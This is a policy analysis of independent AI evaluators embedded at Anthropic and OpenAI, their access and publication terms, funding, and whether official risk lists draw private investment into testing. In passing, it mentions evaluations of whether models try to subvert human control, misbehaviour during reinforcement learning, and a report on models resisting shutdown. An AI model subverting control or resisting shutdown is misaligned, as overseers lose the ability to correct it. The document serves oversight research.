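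Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The company said it can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so it wants outsiders to see that information and publish their conclusions. METR has six people there. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

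OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Subject | Control over scope | Limits on publication |
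|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and alignment | Broad role, described by Anthropic | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Four agreed areas, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access | OpenAI's general terms |
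| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Agreed scope | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for doing well.)

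Evaluators' freedom to publish depends heavily on the detailed terms of their agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the team's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

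Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI must approve the staff, and the access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. In return, Transluce will report every access request OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

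These restrictions have disappointed people who took Altman's promise literally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had offered. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like ordinary contract work.

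Evaluators in this position can still publicly disagree with a developer. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review. Readers can't check redacted evidence, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

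Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not claimed to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

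The larger problem in choosing targets is who decides the scope. Fully independent testing requires someone other than the developer or the government to choose both the subject and the method. METR is closest to this at Anthropic, and even at OpenAI it can set its own priorities within one training run. But a developer can decline to renew an agreement or refuse to open another part of its work. When a government does not say what to test, much of the choice may pass to developers, and evaluators may gain little. In a comment on an earlier online post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio similarly wanted the US government to require developers to give groups like SecureBio access before releasing a model, because otherwise each laboratory would decide for itself.

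### Whether evaluations distract from regulation

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) object to evaluations altogether. They argue that evaluations prevent harm only if a law stops companies from building or releasing models that do badly. They know of no model that a company has had to hold back because of an outside evaluation. They add that evaluators attract money and talented people that could have gone toward campaigning for such a law.

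The campaigners also think evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argue that when experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it is safe. Under evaluations, a company can proceed until somebody demonstrates a danger, and as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a failure to find a danger proves little. The campaigners add that evaluators who depend on developers for access have a reason to avoid criticising them.

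Defenders of evaluations reply that relevant laws already exist, including the EU's AI Act and the statutes in California and New York, and that evaluators' work helped bring them about. They also argue that legislators are reluctant to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so evaluators who develop tests now make a later law easier to write. That law would only have to require what companies already do voluntarily. In response to concerns about independence, they point out that financial regulators also hire people from the industry they supervise, because expertise is scarce.

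The reply about timing is persuasive. The EU's Code could hardly have required "state-of-the-art" evaluations if nobody had built any. The reply about existing laws is only partly right, because both California's law and the EU's Code largely let developers decide whether to release a model. Companies do sometimes act without being forced. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training, though it took this year's incidents to prompt them.

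Nobody has measured whether evaluations draw effort away from regulation, and many evaluators might never have campaigned for it. The objection seems strongest against a government that offers evaluators access and money instead of imposing binding rules, and weaker against one that does both.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that policymakers and companies describe evaluations as if they were technical standards, which experts in a field agree on through a formal process. They worry that this shifts authority from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in subjects such as civil rights and consumer protection to specialists in AI. This is a particular problem for the free-choice view, because if governments leave evaluators to choose, the people choosing will mostly be AI researchers, who may know a great deal about deceptive models but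 very little about housing law.

### Who pays when outsiders bear the harm

A developer has commercial reasons to pay for some tests. A bank won't buy a chatbot that leaks its customers' account details, so the developer will want to find that fault first. It has much less reason to pay for tests of harms to people who aren't its customers, such as a woman whose photograph someone turns into a sexual image, or a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. These people can't take their business elsewhere, and they may never learn which model was involved. Economists call such harms externalities, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing them.

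Catastrophic risks are a partial exception. A developer whose model helped cause a disaster would face ruinous lawsuits and new laws, and many of its staff worry about such disasters anyway. The embedded evaluators' subjects fit this pattern, as they mostly concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the OpenAI agreements centres on discrimination, privacy or child safety, although Transluce studies child safety in its other work. A few pilots from one autumn are weak evidence, particularly as both companies had just promised to do more about loss of control. Still, developers seem unlikely to volunteer to pay for thorough tests of every harm to strangers.

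Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic's own criteria for independence warn against evaluators that depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture has many other clients and could withstand losing this one. A small group that lived on a single developer's fees could not, and would probably hesitate to propose studying something the developer didn't want to hear about.

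Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which avoids that pressure but means somebody else has to cover its salaries. Charitable donors can do so, though they also favour some subjects over others. A public fund, perhaps paid for by a levy on developers, would be the obvious way to support tests that no company wants to buy. It could accept proposals on any subject, so the government would not have to name any risks. But the fund would almost certainly receive more proposals than it could pay for, and a panel would have to decide whether to fund a study of biased hiring or another study of deception. Applicants would look at which projects had won before, so the panel's past choices could become an informal list of targets.

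## Does naming a risk draw private investment to testing it?

The main hope expressed in the Oxford memo is that official guidelines will lead private firms to invest in useful evaluations. A firm will build a test if it expects the test to earn more than it costs.

### When a test is worth building

Suppose a firm is considering whether to build a test of whether AI models can manipulate people. (The figures here are invented.) The test costs $2 million to build. If governments require it, ten developers will pay $1 million each, for a total of $10 million. If they don't, nobody will buy it. The firm therefore breaks even when the chance of a requirement is 20%. If it sees a 10% chance, its expected income is $1 million and it doesn't build the test, but at 40% its expected income is $4 million and it does.

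An official list therefore leads a firm to build a new test only if it raises the chance from below 20% to above it. A guideline that raises the chance from 5% to 15% triples the expected income, but the firm still doesn't build the test. A guideline that raises it from 30% to 50% also changes nothing, because the firm would have built the test anyway. Governments could therefore have a real influence on what firms expect but little on what they build. This also makes the effect hard to measure, because the average over many risks could be close to zero even if naming made a large difference for one or two of them.

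The firm also has to worry about building the wrong test. If officials name a risk but don't explain what evidence they will accept, the requirement may arrive and exclude the firm's product. The expected income is then the $10 million multiplied by both chances:

| Kind of guidance | Chance of a requirement | Chance that the test satisfies it | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, with a requirement planned | 40% | 100% | $4 million |
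| Vague, with a requirement planned | 40% | 40% | $1.6 million |
| Specific, with no requirement planned | 15% | 100% | $1.5 million |
| Risk named, standard kept secret | 40% | 30% | $1.2 million |

Only the first kind of guidance is worth $2 million to this firm. The American cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 resemble the case in the last row, and may be even less attractive to an outside firm because government agencies run the official tests themselves. A developer might still buy a private cyber test to prepare for the official ones, but it couldn't know how closely they matched.

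The $10 million is also optimistic, since the EU's Code may cover as few as five companies. With five customers, income falls to $5 million, and the firm breaks even only if the chance of a requirement is at least 40%. A second firm with a similar test would also halve income if it took half the market. If the requirement is five years away and investors want a return of 15% a year, the $4 million is worth slightly less than $2 million today.

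Some tests would have customers even without a requirement. If banks would pay $1.5 million for a test of whether chatbots leak account details, a 10% chance of a requirement would add $1 million, bringing the expected income to $2.5 million, which is enough to justify the investment. Official guidance should therefore make the most difference for harms to people who aren't the developer's customers, since commercial demand for those tests is weakest. But the prospect of a requirement then has to justify almost the whole investment, so a vague or weak requirement will probably fail to attract it.

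A government can also reduce the cost. A $1 million grant would halve the firm's spending and lower the break-even chance to 10%. Thurnherr and colleagues appear to think that guidelines need this kind of support. For cyber misuse, and for help with biological weapons using unclassified information, they recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups to build tests and possibly oblige AI companies to build them too. These are among the risks that governments name most often, so if being named were enough to attract investment, these tests would be the least likely to need public money.

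### What developers did about manipulation

Harmful manipulation is a useful test case because the EU made assessing it compulsory, the American lists left it out, and developers already held different views of it. If naming a risk strongly affects what companies test, they should have started testing for manipulation, or tested for it more, while the Code was being drafted.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by dropping persuasion from the risks its safety policy tracks. An early version of the policy tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, persuasion risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework". The company would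 rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

OpenAI also listed "research categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Persuasion wasn't on that list either, as Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

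Every draft of the EU's Code since late 2024 had listed manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, including the third draft, published only a month before OpenAI's change. OpenAI may have expected the final Code to be different, or thought it could satisfy the EU through a separate process. Either way, it removed manipulation from its main list of risks despite a public and fairly specific official signal.

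Anthropic also left persuasion out of its policy a month later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared eight companies' policies with the Code. It reported that Anthropic recognised the possible danger but, after consulting experts, considered persuasion "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

The change in the other direction came on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the final Code, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework treats it as a new "critical capability level", the company's term for a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for harmful manipulation, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting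 shutdown*, 2025).

| Date | Document | Treatment of manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | Three drafts of the EU's Code | Compulsory |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Moved outside the framework |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Discussed but left out |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | Compulsory |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta's framework, version 1.1 | Not among its most urgent risks |
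| 20 August 2025 | xAI's framework | No category of its own, though deceiving users is a listed concern |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0 | New capability level |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Capability level kept |

Google DeepMind continued this work in March 2026 with a study that measured how well manipulation works and how readily models attempt it. According to Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a comparison without AI or to a model under "explicit" or "non-explicit" steering. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, looked for changes in behaviour, and debriefed the participants. The company still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory" at that point. A month later it published another version of its framework, according to a commentary on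 the changes, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The contents page of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists manipulation beside CBRN and cyber as a form of misuse.

### What else could explain Google DeepMind's change

The timing and wording suggest that the Code had some influence. Google DeepMind used the phrase "harmful manipulation", which had appeared in the Code's third draft in March. It defined the risk as the misuse of models to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, and the Code similarly refers to "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. A company required to assess this risk had an obvious reason to build its own policy around it.

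But the company also had its own research. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes Google's explanation that the addition "builds on" earlier work. Experiments with human participants take time to design, run and analyse, so Google DeepMind had probably begun the new tests before the Code was final. The ten-week gap is therefore very weak evidence about cause and effect, though the Code could still have been a cause if the company was preparing for the drafts.

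Other explanations are also plausible. Models were becoming more capable, and researchers may have become more worried about what models could persuade people to do. OpenAI's decision in April had drawn public criticism, which gave a competitor a chance to look more careful. A footnote in the September version of Google DeepMind's framework links to guidance from the UK government and to documents from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry body, but not to the EU's Code. Companies don't always cite the rules that influence them, so this is only slight evidence that the Code had no influence.

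The other companies offer a rough comparison. Of the three whose frameworks appeared after the final Code, only Google DeepMind made manipulation a separate category. Meta published its framework four days after the Code, too soon for a considered response. xAI had almost six weeks, which was perhaps enough time to add a category but not to develop a test. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

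Public frameworks may also understate how much the companies were doing. A signatory could test for manipulation and describe the results in its report to the EU's AI Office without changing its published global policy. The AI Office discussed manipulation with signatories in 2026, so at least some of them were presumably working on it. Outsiders can't see those reports in full, so they can't count the tests.

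The Code probably made Google DeepMind more likely to treat manipulation as a separate risk and to keep doing so. The evidence that it caused new spending is much weaker. Any spending it did cause went to the developer's own research team. The hope expressed in the Oxford memo also extends to outside firms, and a developer that builds its own tests may have less reason to buy tests from them.

### An official category without a test

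A template for developers gives a better idea of how ready the field was when the Code listed its four risks. In August 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a free resource with example wording to help companies write the policies that the Code calls for. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with the Code.

For cyberattack, METR's template suggests a measurable danger level: a model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For AI systems that might speed up AI research beyond human control, it similarly suggests a level based on machine learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, it uses the performance of three existing models whose developers had already taken precautions. For manipulation, METR reproduced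 the Code's definition, told developers to define a measurable level, and left the space for it blank.

The list of example tests is also short for some risks. METR suggested ten tests for loss of control and four for CBRN risk, but only two each for cyberattack and manipulation. The two cyber tests are benchmarks that software can score, so a developer can rerun them on each new model. The manipulation entries are earlier studies of how persuasive AI-written text is, one of them about propaganda. They measure effects on human readers, so repeating them for every release would be slow and expensive. METR also wrote sample scenarios, such as a worm that spreads through critical systems, for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

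Manipulation had been compulsory in the drafts for about nine months, and there was still no standard test for it. This suggests that guidance changes documents well before it changes the supply of tests. The November version of METR's template records that METR updated it to cover California's SB 53 within two months of the governor's signature. The lack of a standard test doesn't seem to prove that naming a risk is ineffective, because researchers need longer to design a reliable study of political persuasion than officials need to write a definition.

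The Code's exemption for providers that can't find qualified external evaluators may also weaken demand for new tests. If no firm can test for manipulation, developers have a valid excuse for not paying anyone to do it, and a firm considering developing a test will see no customers. The first qualified evaluator could remove that excuse for every signatory, and would be in a strong position if the AI Office checked how hard developers had looked for one.

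### Agreements that bring access, not money

In the United States, CAISI has research agreements with outside groups that build or run evaluations. A March 2026 NIST presentation lists METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and CSIS (a think tank) among them. More than 290 organisations also take part through a consortium.

NIST gave no sums for these agreements, probably because most don't involve payments to the outside group. Many are cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal agency can contribute staff, equipment and data but can't pay its partner. The benefits NIST lists go mostly to the government, which gets access to private benchmarks and company data. An evaluator may gain expert advice, a better version of its benchmark and a useful relationship, but it still has to pay its staff from other income. Counting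 these agreements as public funding for cyber, chemical or biological tests would be a mistake.

Naming a risk might still attract private money indirectly, and Scale AI's agreement is the clearest example. When the company announced it in early 2025, it mentioned general subjects (mathematics, reasoning and coding) as possibilities and compared the planned evaluations to college readiness tests. Developers of any size would be able to test a model once with Scale and, if they wished, share the results with government institutes in several countries. The government later chose chemistry, which led to Scale's DualChem benchmark.

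This is the most direct known case of a private company building a test for a subject after an official named it. Scale built the test even though developers were not required to use it. Scale had other reasons to invest. It sells services to AI developers and wanted them to use its testing, and a benchmark made with government experts is good advertising.

But Scale would probably have built something else if the government hadn't asked for chemistry. Before the agreement, Scale's safety laboratory had already worked on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biosecurity and cybersecurity, a test of AI agents that browse the web, and a general test of difficult academic questions. The first of these also has a chemistry section, according to METR's template. The government's choice therefore seems to have changed the subject of Scale's next project more than the amount it spent on evaluations.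 A government may be satisfied with that if chemistry was the most important gap. Any project that Scale gave up to make room for chemistry would be a loss, but people outside the company are unlikely to know what it was.

### Spending that followed incidents

Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest $1 billion or more over five years, the largest sum any company has publicly announced for outside evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. The plan doesn't divide the money by risk.

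A government list of risks is unlikely to be the main reason for this plan. The plan followed the incidents of summer 2026, and the White House accord on independent audits may also have made the market look more secure. But the accord describes audits as a service developers should buy, and leaves largely open what the audits should cover. For a consultancy such as Accenture, steady demand for auditors is probably a better reason to hire than a list of risks that nobody has to pay to test.

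This also makes private spending hard to sort by risk. An embedded team might examine a company's monitoring one month and a security incident the next, and each task could bear on loss of control, cyberattack or neither. Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, so a total of fees would omit that work. A good measure would count staff time on each risk, including time that a developer or a charitable donor paid for.

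Counting public grants and contracts as private investment would make the effect of guidance look larger than it is. If a government pays a laboratory to build a test of cyber misuse, spending on cyber tests rises only because of that payment. To show that naming the risk attracted private investment, researchers would need to find firms that spent their own money after the announcement and wouldn't otherwise have done so. They would also need to check whether the grant replaced money that a company had already planned to spend.

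### Thirty years of official tests for search engines

Better measurements exist for an older NIST programme. In the early 1990s, researchers building systems to search large collections of text had no good way to compare them. The largest popular test collection had about 12,000 documents, far fewer than a real system might need to search. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which supplied about 750,000 documents, a set of questions, and human judgements about which documents answered them. Teams from companies and universities ran their systems on the same material and compared results at an annual workshop.

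NIST later commissioned a study of whether this had been worth the money. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) surveyed researchers about how much the programme had contributed to their work. In its bidding game, each respondent saw a dollar value, based partly on the size of their organisation's research staff, and said whether TREC had been worth at least that much. The figure then rose or fell until the answer changed.

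The survey received 404 responses, 93 of them from people at American organisations. The estimated benefits to those organisations were about $105 million between 1991 and 2009, or $153 million after the researchers extrapolated to others in the field. NIST and its partners spent about $29 million. After an adjustment for the timing of costs and benefits, each dollar returned between $3.35 and $5.07.

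These figures support the idea that official tests can be valuable to private firms, but they don't measure new private investment. A company could have saved $1 million by using TREC's documents and spent the savings on something unrelated. The values are respondents' opinions, and the first amount shown in a bidding game can influence their answers. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that people who benefited were more likely to respond, and 91 of the 93 Americans had used the test collections. The survey includes almost no researchers who had ignored TREC or whose subject had lost out because of it.

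The interviews provide more direct evidence about investment. Many researchers, particularly in companies, said that they would have chosen different projects without TREC, and some thought that whole companies might not have existed. According to Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist, the founder of Inktomi, an early search engine, used a formula that a Berkeley researcher had published through TREC. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a government test programme leading to a product that the programme's organisers hadn't planned.

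TREC also divided its work into "tracks", each on a different kind of search, and researchers responded very differently to the subjects NIST picked. Of the 93 American respondents, 62 had used material from the web search track, and 74% of those users considered it very important to their research. Only 25 had used the spam track, and 16% of them considered it very important. Both tracks had NIST's name and support, but researchers evidently judged each by its usefulness. A government that puts a risk on its list therefore shouldn't assume that private effort will follow.

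A successful test could also lose influence over time. Varian said TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s because its collections didn't keep pace with the amount of material search companies were handling. AI models change faster, so an official test could lose its value to private firms within a year or two unless someone keeps replacing it.

TREC is good evidence for supplying tests, but only indirect evidence for naming what they should cover. Companies had been reluctant to build large test collections because competitors would share the benefits, and NIST solved this problem by building the collections itself. A guideline that only names manipulation doesn't solve it. If a firm publishes a good test, developers may copy it for free, but if it keeps the test private, it has to persuade customers to trust something they can't inspect.

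### What clear rules did for medical devices

Research on medical devices separates the effect of clear instructions from that of supplying a test. American companies can't sell a high-risk device, such as a heart valve, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied three decades of these approvals. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than the second. Stern estimated that this delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

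The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. The first device in a new official category faced a long wait even when the FDA had already approved very similar technology under another category. Stern concluded that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it.

She then looked at four FDA documents setting out criteria for particular heart devices, including stents and replacement valves. Average approval times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months after publication. Because the FDA might have chosen devices whose approvals were getting faster anyway, Stern also matched each one with two similar devices that had no such guidance. The most cautious estimate was a reduction of 6.1 months, or 41%. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also reports that objective guidelines meaningfully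 reduced approval times.

This is the strongest evidence here that specific official guidance has practical value to firms, though the sample was small, and only 15 of its 64 applications came after the guidance. The evidence is also about speed, and Stern didn't show that more companies entered the market after the FDA published its criteria. She did find that small, privately held firms made up a smaller share of pioneers (7% to 17%, depending on the definition) than of later entrants (14% to 23%). That fits the view that uncertainty discourages firms with little money, but small firms may avoid going first for other reasons too.

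For the hypothetical manipulation test, saving six months would be worth roughly $270,000 to a firm that expected $4 million and wanted a 15% return. That could matter to a firm near its break-even point, but it wouldn't justify developing a test with no likely customers. Clear criteria would help more by raising the chance that the finished test satisfies the requirement, an effect that Stern's figures don't measure.

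A later study suggests that more official direction does not always help. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined cases in which the FDA removed requirements from some established types of device. More firms entered those markets, and the quantity and quality of new technologies rose, most of all among smaller firms and those with little experience of regulation. This is compatible with the earlier study, since clearer rules and fewer rules both reduce the cost of getting a product approved.

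Device makers, however, have customers whatever the FDA does, because hospitals need heart valves, while a firm that sells tests of political manipulation may have no buyers unless a government requires the tests. Removing the requirement would save developers money, but the evaluation firm could lose its whole market. The device studies are therefore more relevant to developers, who have to comply with rules, than to the firms that hope to sell them tests.

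### How large the effect probably is

Naming a risk probably draws private investment to testing it. Scale built the chemistry test that officials asked for, Google DeepMind adopted a category that the EU had made compulsory, and evidence from search engines and medical devices is consistent with firms responding to official tests and clear criteria. None of these cases measures new private spending on AI evaluations, so confidence in this conclusion should be moderate at best.

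Naming a risk probably does little by itself to draw private investment to testing it. OpenAI dropped persuasion while the EU was preparing to make assessment of manipulation compulsory, and a month after the final Code, METR had no measurable danger level to suggest for manipulation. The effect could be much larger if a government also gave firms a credible requirement, explained what evidence would satisfy it, and paid for part of the early work. No study has separated the effects of these measures for AI, so any precise estimate would be a guess.

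The EU may soon provide a better test, because the Code requires developers to assess manipulation but not necessarily discrimination. Researchers could count the outside firms that offer tests for each risk and ask them how much they have spent on those tests, starting with the years before the Code's first draft. If requiring developers to assess a risk attracts investment, spending on manipulation tests should grow faster than spending on discrimination tests. Researchers would also have to allow for the cost of experiments with human participants, which could limit manipulation testing even if the requirement was encouraging investment.

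## Does a narrow list reduce independent testing of other risks?

The main worry in the Oxford memo is that overconfident guidance will leave evaluators less able to experiment. Thurnherr and colleagues also think that unknown risks "will almost certainly emerge", so guidance could discourage the experiments that would have found them.

A narrow list reduces independent testing of other risks only if evaluators would have run more of those tests without it. A fall in their share of all tests doesn't show this. If a government lists cyberattacks and evaluators build ten new cyber tests, discrimination tests become a smaller share of the total even if evaluators run as many of them as before.

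### How a list could crowd out other work

The most obvious way a narrow list could reduce other testing is by redirecting funding. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for AI evaluations and would have spent half of it on subjects such as privacy and discrimination. If it responds to an official list by spending $8 million on weapons and cyberattack, other subjects lose $3 million. But if a second foundation enters the field because of the list and pays only for cyber tests, other subjects lose no funding.

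Control of money and computing also affects who can choose what to test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by government AI institutes. They found that evaluators who had authority over a test's design, but did not control resources such as computing, funding and access to models, were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no record shows that they ran the models. Such evaluators can suggest a new subject, but they need somebody else's agreement to test it. If the people who control the computing follow an official list, the evaluators will probably have to follow it too.

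Access to models could narrow in a similar way. Outside evaluations are usually ones that a company has volunteered for or is paying for, so the company controls the terms, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A company with more requests than it can handle might reasonably start with the risks that governments have named. Standard terms of access could reinforce that preference. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access that correspond to the requirements in the EU's Code. These would help someone testing for weapons knowledge, but a researcher studying bias might still have to negotiate access from scratch.

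Legal protection can follow a list as well, since a safe harbour for security research leaves people who study discrimination exposed.

An official list's influence on attention is harder to trace. It could affect which thesis subjects students choose, which stories journalists cover and which themes conference organisers pick, without any money changing hands. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives some idea of how far official categories spread, and suggests that people who start from them can still add others. It proposes a list of risks for auditors of leading AI companies, and most of the list matches company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU's Code. The list deliberately leaves out structural risks, which arise when AI changes the incentives and institutions around it, but includes emotional dependence on AI, psychosis and self-harm, none of which is on the American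 security lists.

Finally, a developer that has tested every risk on the list can claim to have done what the government asked. That gives it a good answer to critics and less reason to help anyone test for something else. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who work for model developers. One, from a commercial company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". On that account, if regulation covers four risks, developers will often test for other risks only when doing so helps their business.

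### A simple model of an evaluator's effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a standard economic account of how people divide effort between tasks, discusses teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear writing, which the test doesn't measure. This shift depends on whether doing more of one task makes the other harder.

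A simplified version of their model applies to evaluators. Let e1 be an evaluator's effort on listed risks and e2 the effort on unlisted ones. The evaluator earns w1 for each unit of listed work and w2 for each unit of unlisted work. These rewards can include reputation and personal satisfaction as well as money. The cost of the effort is:

(e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work interact. If k is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, perhaps because the same three engineers have to do both. If k is zero, neither affects how hard the other is. If k is negative, each makes the other easier, as when software written for a cyber test also runs a privacy test.

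The evaluator keeps adding effort to each kind of work until another unit would cost as much as it earns. This gives two conditions:

w1 = e1 + k·e2

w2 = e2 + k·e1

Solving them for the unlisted work gives:

e2 = (w2 − k·w1)/(1 − k²)

Now suppose a government publishes a list, and the reward for listed work rises from 1 to 1.6 while the reward for unlisted work stays at 1.

| How the two kinds of work interact | k | Listed effort (e1) | Unlisted effort (e2) |
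|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | Rises from 0.67 to 1.47 | Falls from 0.67 to 0.27 |
| They are unrelated | 0 | Rises from 1.0 to 1.6 | Stays at 1.0 |
| They share tools and skills | −0.5 | Rises from 2.0 to 2.8 | Rises from 2.0 to 2.4 |

When testing for listed risks competes with testing for unlisted ones, the evaluator does more work in total but cuts work on unlisted risks by more than half. If the reward for work on listed risks reached 2, work on unlisted risks would stop. When the two kinds of testing share tools and skills, the same list increases testing for unlisted risks.

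All three cases probably occur in AI evaluation. A small team can't hire quickly, so over a few months a large contract for cyber tests is likely to displace other work. Over several years, shared tools may matter more. UK AISI publishes free evaluation software called Inspect, and other researchers have built their own test systems on it. A group that studies bias could do the same. Separate specialist organisations come closest to the case where k is zero. The National Fair Housing Alliance, for example, is unlikely to start testing malware even if that work pays more.

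The calculation's weakest assumption is that the list doesn't change the reward for unlisted work. If donors move their money to listed subjects, w2 falls. In the case with shared tools, a fall in w2 from 1 to 0.7 cancels the whole gain, and a larger fall leaves less unlisted testing than before. Developers' claims to have done what the government asked would also reduce w2 by leaving fewer buyers for other tests. Restrictions on access and legal threats would instead make unlisted work harder, which the formula leaves out.

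Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model also includes a worker who dislikes risk and an employer who can't measure every task accurately. They found that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as competing tasks become harder to measure. In the extreme case, where the tasks are perfect substitutes and the employer can't measure one of them at all, a fixed wage is best. This is a reason to be cautious about rewarding cyber tests when the same evaluators might otherwise study manipulation, which is harder to measure. But if the tasks support each other instead of competing, the case for rewarding the measurable one becomes stronger.

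### What the coverage studies counted

Public benchmarks show little sign that official lists have already narrowed testing. If they had, there should be many tests for listed risks and few for others, but the pattern is almost the reverse. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code. They chose most of the six after reviewing which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using, and left out tests of pure coding and mathematics.

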